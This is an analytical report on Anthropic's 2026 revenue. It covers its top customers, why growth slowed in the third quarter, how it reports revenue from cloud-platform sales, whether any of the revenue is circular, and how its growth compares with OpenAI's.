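Anthropic's five largest customers seem to have increased their spending much more slowly than the rest. Their share of revenue may therefore have fallen both because other customers spent more and because their own spending grew little. If the top five supplied 29% of revenue in the second quarter, as they did over the first half, they spent about $3.4 billion that quarter. Their spending then rose by only about 6% in the third quarter, while everyone else's rose by about 64%. If their share was already falling by the second quarter, their spending grew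 somewhat faster in the third, perhaps by 15%.

### Who the largest customers are

Anthropic did not name the two 12% customers. The usual guess is Cursor, a coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, and GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant. QbitAI attributes this guess to The Information, which reported that some investors suspected Cursor and GitHub Copilot but that the customers' identities were not confirmed.

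The guess is plausible. GitHub Copilot and Cursor both send programmers' requests to models such as Claude, so each buys tokens for many users. GitHub began offering Claude in Copilot in 2024, and Cursor said in 2025 that its most expensive plan depended on multi-year agreements with Anthropic and other model makers. This is evidence that they were large customers, but others may have been larger.

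If the guess is right, the money now comes from Microsoft and SpaceX. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, on 14 August 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), so Cursor was still independent for about half of the third quarter. Microsoft could also be a large customer through products other than Copilot.

Both companies also sell computing capacity to Anthropic, so headlines about them can be confusing. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes money that Anthropic pays SpaceX and is not evidence about what SpaceX or Cursor pays Anthropic.

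The identities matter because both suspected customers have alternatives to Claude. Cursor and Copilot let their users choose among several companies' models. Cursor also has its own model, Composer 2.5, which Anysphere built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) covered reports that Microsoft was replacing outside models with its own to save money. If Microsoft is in the top five, the reported switch could be one reason the group's spending grew so slowly.

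In late August, OpenAI announced that it planned to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November because of Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. Users who lose access to OpenAI's models may turn to Claude, but they may equally turn to Composer or SpaceX's own models, which SpaceX has an obvious reason to promote.

### What customers have promised to spend

Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) explain in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

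Contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, known as "remaining performance obligations", rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. That was a 28% increase, while quarterly revenue grew 47%. The June amount equalled about 85 days of revenue at the second quarter's pace, and the September amount equalled about 75 days at the third quarter's. Anthropic signed more business under contract, but its uncommitted business grew faster.

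The contracts guarantee even less of the next quarter's revenue than this suggests, because some of the $13.8 billion covers service in later years. But that total probably understates what these customers will spend. A company that promises $10 million a year and regularly uses $50 million worth of tokens normally adds only the promised amount. Accounting rules also let companies leave contracts that last a year or less out of the total.

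Anthropic's pricing policy may make it harder to sign more of these contracts. The Information reports that Anthropic's reluctance to discount has given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. Customers have less reason to commit to several years of spending with one supplier while another is competing on price.

### Customers who switch supplier

A company that uses Claude through the API can switch to another supplier fairly easily, often by changing a few lines of code. It then has to test its product again, since instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. Many companies instead keep accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI and send each kind of work to whichever model currently does it best.

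Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra. Cursor has also been paying a competitor since Anthropic released Claude Code, and each new Anthropic product for a particular profession may put more customers in that position.

Cost is another reason to move. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes "sticker shock" among companies in June, and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consultancy Bain found that the expected value had not arrived. By August, customers were replacing Anthropic's most powerful model with cheaper ones, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026). Customers can do this without leaving Anthropic, for example by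 moving from Fable to Sonnet, but Anthropic then earns less per token.

The broader data from that summer also favour OpenAI, though they are weak. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports a shift towards OpenAI among US companies that use Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software. Ramp's data cover only its own clients, whose spending may not resemble that of the 250 customers who matter most to Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in mid-August and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that tokens are a poor measure of spending.

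Anthropic may also turn away some customers. Customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

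However, the 900% net revenue retention figure already includes every customer who left before October, so departures and cutbacks were clearly small compared with the increases elsewhere. But because it compares spending with a year earlier, the figure can stay high even after spending starts to fall. For example, a customer that spent $100,000 in the third quarter of 2025, $1.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $900,000 in the third would have net revenue retention of 900%, even though its spending had just fallen by 40%.

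## Why did growth slow between the second and third quarters?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, with most of the slowdown in August and September. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Much of the rest of the slowdown probably came from heavy users trimming their spending over the summer, but Anthropic does not publish monthly revenue, so the size of each cause is uncertain.

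A larger base explains some of the fall in percentage growth, but not the drop in dollars added, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Anthropic would have needed another $1.4 billion in third-quarter revenue, about 8% more, to match the second quarter's increase. Another quarter of 144% growth would have taken revenue to $28 billion.

### Run-rate revenue from the end of 2025 to October 2026

Run-rate revenue shows when growth slowed more precisely than quarterly totals do, because each run-rate figure covers only about four weeks. The April figure in the table below, $30 billion, comes from press reports and is the least well documented, but it fits the accounts, in which revenue averaged an annual rate of $19 billion in the first quarter and $46 billion in the second.

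Anthropic's revenue run-rate passed $47 billion in May, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). It was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*.

Anthropic supplied the missing October figure in a second amendment to its S-1, which the SEC accepted on 10 November. The run-rate was about $81 billion at 31 October (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). Anthropic used the same formula as before. It calculates the run-rate from internal data that no outsider has verified, and cautions that actual revenue may differ materially (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

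| Date | Run-rate revenue ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | Futurum Group |
| February 2026 | 14 | Futurum Group |
| April 2026 | about 30 | Press reports |
| May 2026 | more than 47 | Lipschultz and Metz |
| End of July 2026 | more than 65 | Axios |
| 30 September 2026 | about 71 | Estimate by Ehsan |
| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | Ehsan; EconoTimes |

The run-rate grew by about 33% a month from the end of 2025 to the end of July, and by less than 8% a month over the next three months. Growth had already slowed to between 11% and 18% a month from May to the end of July, depending on when in May the run-rate passed $47 billion.

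### August and September

A run-rate of $65 billion is about $5.4 billion a month. If sales had stayed at that level all quarter, revenue would have been about $16.25 billion, $4.7 billion more than in the second quarter. So nearly nine-tenths of the third quarter's increase came from growth up to July, and growth in August and September added little.

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, also concluded in October from the preliminary revenue figure that Anthropic "barely grew from July to September". 华尔街见闻, citing the financial blog ZeroHedge, calculated growth of 3.4% a month in August and September if the $65 billion was July's average pace, and 6.6% if it was the pace on the last day of July.

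Both estimates use the preliminary revenue of $16.8 billion. Anthropic later filed $16,956 million, which makes them somewhat higher. If July's revenue was $5.42 billion, August and September together brought in $11.54 billion. Assuming that revenue grew by the same factor *g* in each month:

5.42 × (*g* + *g*²) = 11.54, so *g* ≈ 1.043

The table repeats this calculation for the other case, using 华尔街见闻's estimate of $5.2 billion for July.

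| | If $65 billion was July's average pace | If $65 billion was the pace on 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| July revenue | $5.42 billion | $5.2 billion |
| August revenue | $5.65 billion | $5.64 billion |
| September revenue | $5.89 billion | $6.12 billion |
| Monthly growth in August and September | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| September revenue, annualised | $70.7 billion | $73.4 billion |
| Rise from September to October's $81 billion | 15% | 10% |

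In the first case, growth nearly stopped and then rebounded sharply in October. In the second, it held at roughly 8% to 10% a month from August to October. Because the July and October figures are fixed, a weaker September means faster growth in October.

Anthropic's formula supports the first case because it uses the previous 28 days, which makes the result close to a July average. However, the press reported the July figure before the S-1 became public, and Anthropic may have calculated it differently. If July's revenue was just 2% lower than the run-rate implies, the estimate of growth in August and September rises from 4.3% to 6.3% a month. All of these estimates are far below the 33% a month of the previous seven months.

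### Price cuts and discounts

Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth about 52%. Revenue would have risen by $6.0 billion, still less than in the second quarter. Price reductions therefore explain about two-fifths of the $1.4 billion difference between the two quarters' increases, and only a small part of the fall in percentage growth.

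The best-known price cut came too late to explain a weak August. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) attributes the slowdown more to prices than to the summer, partly because Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by about 40%. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, with nine days of the quarter left, and Heffernan (2026), in *AI Development*, dates a wider round of price cuts to the same day.

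Metered sales were about $150 million a day in September, so a 40% cut on all of them for nine days would have cost about $550 million. That estimate assumes every customer switched on the first day and ran no extra tasks, but many customers were not using Opus at all. Most of the $600 million must have come from contract discounts and earlier model versions.

The $600 million may also understate the effect of cheaper AI. It covers lower prices for Anthropic's own products but probably leaves out customers who moved from Fable to Sonnet or to another company's model. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, fell from about 53% of usage in early August to 45% by September, based on data from the corporate card company Ramp. But lower prices also encourage some customers to use more, which partly offsets the $600 million.

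### Cutbacks by the heaviest users

Ramp's data show that the companies that spend most on AI cut back in August. The top 1% of its customers spent $9,873 per employee in July, about 13% less in August and $9,568 in September, according to SaaStr. These firms account for about 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm's spending rose, but it was only about $16 per employee, so replacing one heavy spender would take about 600 new median firms with the same number of employees.

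These figures are limited evidence about Anthropic because they cover spending with all AI companies. Ramp also says that the top 1% is a small group whose average fluctuates a lot. Ramp's customers, more than 85,000 businesses, lean towards start-ups and technology firms. Still, the dip came in the same month that Anthropic's growth slowed, and Anthropic also earns a large share of its revenue from a few heavy users.

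Some large companies had begun to limit AI use before the quarter started. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported in June that Uber had capped employees' use after spending its annual Claude Code budget in four months. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of staff by tokens used because employees were running throwaway tasks to climb it. GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based billing, which showed many developers the cost of heavy use for the first time.

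The Amazon case suggests that some of the spring's usage had little value to the customers paying for it. If so, the second quarter was unusually strong, and part of the slowdown was a correction. It isn't clear how common such usage was, and Amazon employees gaming a leaderboard may not be typical of Claude customers.

Engineering departments still made up 72% of the business AI spending in October that Ramp could assign to a department, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says their spending had fallen from its summer high even though engineers were using AI more. Lower prices or a switch to cheaper models would produce that pattern.

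### OpenAI and cheaper models

*The bill came due*, a newsletter from the consultancy Columbus Global, reports that OpenAI cut the price of a GPT-5.6 model by 80% in early August, three weeks after launching it. The timing of the cut fits Anthropic's slowdown better than the timing of Opus 5.5 does. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that several public indexes of token prices also fell over the same months.

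Blodget thinks companies were also using cheaper Chinese models instead of Claude for some work. Many of these models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, so hosting companies can compete to offer the same model at the lowest price. 华尔街见闻 adds that Meta and Google were selling capable models at steep discounts.

Few customers seem to have left Anthropic altogether. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share of US businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a further rise of 0.34 points in August. OpenAI did worse in both months but gained 1.12 points in September, when Anthropic gained 0.25. If competition hurt Anthropic in August, it was mostly because customers who kept paying for Claude moved some of their work to competitors.

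OpenAI's sales suggest that it won some of this work. Its run-rate was about $40 billion in August, and *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (roughly, "Anthropic's revenue growth slows and AI stocks sell off as the market reassesses growth and capital spending"; 吕, 2026) puts it at about $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI may define run-rate differently, but on these figures its sales grew faster than Anthropic's over those weeks. Weak demand for AI is therefore less likely to explain the whole slowdown.

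### Anthropic's models and the June withdrawal

Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to users disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with the data retention terms for Fable, which Anthropic discusses in its S-1. A bank or law firm may be unable to use a model if the supplier keeps copies of confidential material.

Ramp's two posts support part of this, describing business uptake of Fable first as slower than expected and then as mediocre. Weak demand for Fable costs Anthropic more revenue because Fable's price is high, but neither Ramp nor Mowshowitz estimates how much revenue Anthropic lost. Opinion of the Opus models was also mixed. In August, PitchBook analyst Rolfes told Axios that Opus 4.8 could cost less per finished task than rival models because it succeeded more often.

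The US Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The withdrawal can't by itself explain a weak third quarter, because almost all of it fell in the second. Any sales lost in those 19 days lowered second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look slightly higher. The withdrawal could have done longer-lasting damage if customers moved work to another supplier in June and kept it there, or became wary of relying on a model that the government could remove. But the run-rate rose by about $18 billion between May and the end of July, a period that includes the withdrawal, and the weakest months came after the models had returned.

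### Summer holidays

Holidays reduce AI use because people still direct most of it. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that business token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. If agents were doing most of the work around the clock, usage would be more even. Anthropic also warns that holidays can affect its run-rate.

SaaStr compares the summer with Christmas, when spending falls by about 20% for two weeks, which reduces a quarter's revenue by about 3%. An August dip would have to be roughly two and a half times as large to explain the whole $1.4 billion gap, which is a good argument against holidays as the only cause. But a dip the size of the Christmas one would still have cost Anthropic about $500 million. Together with the $600 million from price reductions, that would explain over three-quarters of the gap.

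The fall and recovery in spending by Ramp's top 1% also look like a holiday effect, though September spending was still 3% below July's. The previous summer offers less support for this explanation, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about $410 million in the quarter before. But the company was growing so fast then that new business could easily have hidden a seasonal dip, and a single earlier summer is limited evidence.

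### Shortage of compute

Blodget also suggests that Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to meet demand, which would be a much less worrying reason for slow growth. Some evidence points to a shortage. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A company with ample capacity would have little reason to pay the higher price.

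However, Anthropic also needs compute to train new models, so its compute spending does not measure how much capacity served customers. The extra compute also eased any shortage. Anthropic cut prices in September, which would be odd if it already had more demand than it could serve, unless Opus 5.5 also needed less compute per task. A shortage may have held back sales at times, but the evidence for falling prices and customer cutbacks is stronger.

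### October and November

The $81 billion run-rate is good evidence that sales growth picked up in October, although by how much depends on the September estimate. 华尔街见闻 put the run-rate at $69 billion to $74 billion at the end of September. Even from $74 billion, another month of 6.6% growth would have brought it to only about $79 billion. Mowshowitz had expected growth to improve in the fourth quarter.

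Ramp's data show much weaker growth in October. Its customers' spending on Anthropic tokens rose by only 0.5%, and on OpenAI's by 2.1%, according to Kharazian. The average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month while total AI spending rose by 1.65%, so customers must have used nearly 30% more tokens.

Both sets of figures could be right. Ramp's token figures leave out subscriptions, which had been growing faster than Anthropic's metered sales, and Ramp's customers may differ from the large companies that provide much of Anthropic's revenue. October also had a small calendar advantage, because the 28 days to 30 September include Labor Day, while the 28 days to 31 October include no holiday that most American businesses observe. One extra working day in twenty could account for a few percentage points of October's rise, but not all of it.

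Other signs from October were mostly encouraging. The top 1% of Ramp's customers increased their spending per employee by 9%, to about $10,200, above July's peak. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 points to 44.8%, while OpenAI's share was flat. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of classified AI spending, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian doubts their spending can replace growth from engineers, partly because support work suits cheaper models.

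There is less evidence about November, and falling prices make it harder to guess. Anthropic cut Haiku's price by 90% in October to match an OpenAI model (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*), and it cut Fable's by 20% on 9 November. SpaceX's AI business was also gaining customers quickly. In October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid for it, up 2.2 percentage points from September. Thanksgiving would have reduced usage late in November. According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

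At October's pace, a full quarter's revenue would be about $20 billion. For Anthropic to add another $5.4 billion in the fourth quarter, sales would need to grow by 8% to 10% in both November and December. Matching the third quarter's 47% growth would require monthly growth of about 20%.

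## What does Anthropic count as revenue?

Anthropic counts the full price customers pay for Claude as revenue, even when Amazon, Google or Microsoft makes the sale and keeps part of the money. The fees it paid Amazon and Google were just under 8% of revenue in 2025. At that rate, deducting the fees would lower third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to about $15.6 billion. It would hardly change the twelvefold growth, because it would lower revenue in both years.

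### A $100 sale through a cloud platform

Suppose a company buys $100 of Claude use through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $16, which is close to the average fee in 2025. Anthropic could report the sale in two ways:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Platform fee recorded as a cost | $16 | $0 |
| Left for Anthropic's other costs and profit | $84 | $84 |

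Anthropic's profit is the same under both methods, but gross reporting makes a company look larger and its profit margin smaller. If Anthropic's other costs on the sale were $74, it would make $10 either way, which is 10% of gross revenue and about 12% of net revenue.

US accounting rules limit which method a company can use. A seller that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and reports the full price, while a company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an "agent" and reports its own share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the test depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business model can still use different methods because their contracts and their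 arguments to the SEC differ.

Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. This reasoning comes from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September, as described in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (roughly, "Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes its own weak spot"). Anthropic records the platforms' fees under "sales, marketing and partner" costs. Claude's list prices are the same at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which is consistent with Anthropic setting the price but does not settle who controls the service.

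### How much Anthropic sells through the platforms

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through cloud platforms, up from about a ninth in 2023.

| Period | Share of revenue through cloud platforms | Amount ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | less than 0.01 | 龙; amount derived |
| 2024 | 32% | about 0.12 | 龙; amount derived |
| 2025 | 47% | 2.16 | 龙 |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | about 7.8 | EconoTimes; amount derived |

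The figures for 2023 to 2025 cover Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), covers cloud marketplaces in general and may include Microsoft. The platforms' share of sales rose quickly until 2025 and then levelled off, so direct sales and platform sales grew at about the same rate in early 2026.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through them. If that fee and their 48% share of Anthropic's sales held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid them about $1.3 billion that quarter. The fee may have changed, especially if Anthropic negotiated better terms as its sales grew.

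Amazon and Google also collect many customers' payments and pass them on to Anthropic. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and 60% of that was due through the two companies, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. Amazon and Google can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing capacity or how hard they promote Claude. In return, Anthropic gets access to large sales forces and to companies that already have cloud accounts.

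### OpenAI's accusation

OpenAI criticized this accounting well before the S-1 became public. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, called Anthropic's run-rate "inflated" in an April memo to staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Dresser put the overstatement at about $8 billion, which would reduce Anthropic's run-rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, just below OpenAI's of about $24 billion.

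The later figures confirm that Anthropic reports platform sales gross, but they do not support an $8 billion overstatement. If 48% of sales go through platforms that charge a 16% fee, fees would make up about $2.3 billion of a $30 billion run-rate, leaving $27.7 billion, still ahead of OpenAI. Fees would reach $8 billion only if the platforms kept about 56% of their sales instead of 16%.

Part of the disagreement may come from OpenAI's different deal with Microsoft. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal and books only its own share, about 20 cents per dollar according to Futurum Group. Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar from sales through cloud platforms. If it counted only 20 cents, its $30 billion run-rate would fall by about $11.5 billion, but that would leave out most of the money it receives from those sales.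 Part of the gap may reflect who pays to run the models, since Anthropic also buys computing capacity from the platforms and records that cost separately.

Other predictions were more accurate. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that net reporting would lower revenue by 6% to 10%, and the 2025 fees fall in the middle of that range. Futurum Group correctly said in June that gross reporting inflated Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that report net, but the effect is modest. Futurum Group also expected the gap between run-rate and audited revenue to be a major topic once the S-1 appeared, but the two roughly matched in the second quarter. Anthropic had evidently not been using a more generous method for its headline figures than for its accounts.

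PitchBook described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's "largest revenue counterparties", which is fair if it means the companies that pass money to Anthropic but misleading if it means the buyers. No customer accounted for more than 10% of nine-month revenue, so Anthropic must be counting the businesses that use Claude as its customers, rather than the platforms that bill them.

Whether gross reporting is the right treatment remains partly open. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so SEC staff evidently did not insist on a different method. Their questions and Anthropic's replies should become public in mid-December at the earliest, because the SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before releasing such letters. These letters can be revealing. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found that SEC staff had asked SpaceX why it had not filed its computing agreement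 with Anthropic as a material contract.

### Investors, suppliers, resellers and customers

Several large companies have more than one financial relationship with Anthropic:

| Company | Owns a stake | Supplies compute | Resells Claude | Buys Claude for its own products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, about 14.7% | Yes | Yes | Amount not published |
| Google | Yes, about 13.7% | Yes | Yes | Amount not published |
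| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for GitHub Copilot |
| SpaceX | None known | Yes | No | Yes, through Cursor |

The two percentages are projections for after the listing, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, whose holders Anthropic describes as "primarily strategic business partners". These shares generally carry no votes, which limits the two companies' control over Anthropic, but they still gain financially when its value rises.

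Some smaller investors are customers too. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called his company "an early investor, customer, and partner" in a July post that Fortune (2026) reproduced.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell or develop AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic says in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute.

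### Is the revenue circular?

Revenue is circular when a company's own money comes back to it as sales. Suppose Anthropic pays a supplier $100 for compute, and the supplier spends $60 of it on Claude subscriptions that its staff never use. Anthropic would report $60 of revenue even though no one wanted the product.

Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's cloud. Amazon also gives Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Money that Amazon supplied can therefore raise Amazon's own sales, but it does not add to Anthropic's revenue, which grows only when someone buys Claude.

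Money could return to Anthropic more directly through SpaceX, which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute and whose subsidiary Cursor buys Claude. But Cursor was a customer before SpaceX took it over, and it buys Claude to serve programmers who pay for its coding tool. Those sales would be circular only if SpaceX were funding purchases that Cursor's users did not want.

Google's financing gives Anthropic a possible motive to push up sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If sales through Google's cloud count towards those targets, Google has some influence over whether Anthropic meets them. Amazon has a different incentive, because it records gains when Anthropic's valuation rises. Rijo reports that those gains exceeded Amazon's advertising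 income in one quarter of 2026.

But a motive is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would include contracts that require an investor to buy Claude in exchange for a stake or a compute deal, or large purchases that the buyer never uses. Investors paying well above market prices would also be suspicious.

If a company made a large share of its sales to its own investors, that would at least justify a closer look. For comparison, Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, supplied about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Anthropic has not published an equivalent total.

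Purchases by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX for their own use made up at most 21% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, because its five largest customers together supplied that share. At least 79%, or $13.4 billion, therefore came from other customers. Their true share is probably higher, since the top five may include companies with no stake in Anthropic and no compute to sell.

This limit does not cover every kind of circularity. The remaining customers may include Salesforce and other smaller investors, and start-ups that spend money raised from the same investors. A cloud platform could also give customers free credits to spend on Claude, and so pay for what looks like an ordinary sale. These sums would have to be very large to explain much of a $15.6 billion increase in quarterly revenue. Thousands of businesses each spend at least $100,000 a year, so most of the revenue much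 more likely reflects real demand.

### Customers who break the rules

Some real demand comes from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. Sacra reports that they supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue. They breached either Anthropic's usage policy, which limits what people may do with a model, or its commercial terms, which cover matters such as who may buy access and whether they may resell it. Anthropic has not published a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of this revenue came from dangerous or illegal uses and how much from contract violations.

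The same percentage of third-quarter revenue would be about $850 million to $1.2 billion. Without it, revenue would have grown by 36% to 39% from the second quarter instead of 47%. This comparison removes the money only from the third quarter, so it shows the effect if Anthropic had suddenly closed all of these accounts.

Enforcement would mainly reduce future sales, because Anthropic has already provided the service behind the revenue it reported. It might lose less than 5% to 7%, because some customers would probably change their behaviour and keep paying, and others might open new accounts under different names. When compute is scarce, Anthropic could also sell the freed capacity to other customers.

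The loss could also exceed the estimate, because Anthropic may not know about every breach and stricter identity checks could discourage customers who follow the rules. The estimated amount is large enough to matter as Anthropic's growth slows, but too small to explain its past growth.

### What happens to the twelvefold multiple

A change in accounting affects growth only if it removes a different proportion of revenue in each year. Let *s* be the share of sales that goes through platforms and *f* the fraction the platforms keep. The multiple under net reporting is then:

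12.27 × (1 − *s* × *f* in 2026) ÷ (1 − *s* × *f* in 2025)

With a 16.25% fee in both years and platform shares of 48% and 47%, the growth multiple is 12.25. The platform share in the third quarter of 2025 may have differed from the full-year average, but if it was only 32%, as in 2024, the multiple would still be 11.9. Counting only 20 cents of each dollar of platform sales, an extreme method, would still give a multiple of about 12.1, although it would reduce third-quarter 2026 revenue to about $10.4 billion.

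The table compares adjustments to both years with adjustments to 2026 alone. The second column is deliberately harsh because it leaves the 2025 figure unchanged.

| What is removed | Multiple if removed from both years | Multiple if removed only from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees | 12.25 | 11.3 |
| The largest customers | about 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Customers in breach of the rules | 12.3, if their share was the same | 11.4 to 11.7 |

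The calculation that excludes the largest customers leaves out the top five in 2026 and, in 2025, the two that each supplied 12% of revenue. The growth multiple rises because Anthropic depended more on its biggest customers in 2025. Removing the top five from both years would raise it further.

If all three adjustments were applied only to 2026, with a 7% share for customers in breach, revenue would still be about 8.3 times as high as a year earlier, assuming the fees and breaches are spread evenly across customers. A fair comparison would adjust both years, and on the available figures revenue would then be close to twelve times as high.

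## How does the growth compare with that of other AI and software companies?

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue at OpenAI, its main rival, grew a little less than threefold. No other company seems to have grown this fast with $17 billion of quarterly revenue, at least without a merger. The closest precedents are the Covid-19 vaccine makers Moderna and BioNTech, which grew at least as fast in 2021 but were less than half the size. Both had lost most of that revenue by 2023.

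### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. OpenAI's figure comes from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's *annualised* revenue topped $20 billion that year, about 50% more than its actual revenue for the year.

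OpenAI is still private, so its 2026 figures come from press reports of what it told investors. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives the figures for the first two quarters, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure.

| Period | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic as a multiple of OpenAI |
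|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 0.35 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 10 | 1.7 |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI on quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its run-rate revenue had passed OpenAI's by early April, at $30 billion against about $25 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). The research group Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to both companies' run-rates and estimated that Anthropic's would pass OpenAI's in August 2026, with a range of February 2026 to April 2027.

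Anthropic will almost certainly finish ahead of OpenAI for all of 2026 as well. It had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months and OpenAI had about $22.4 billion, so OpenAI would need nearly $11 billion more revenue than Anthropic in the fourth quarter to catch up.

Reports of OpenAI's growth over the year differ slightly. The Straits Times gives "nearly threefold", while the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives 2.6-fold in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time, up nearly 50% on the quarter"). Both cite Bloomberg. On either figure, Anthropic's growth multiple was more than four times OpenAI's.

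Anthropic and OpenAI grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, 47% and nearly 50% respectively. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had a run-rate of roughly $50 billion by the end of September. Anthropic's was then about $71 billion, so its lead had narrowed from around 60% in the summer to around 40%.

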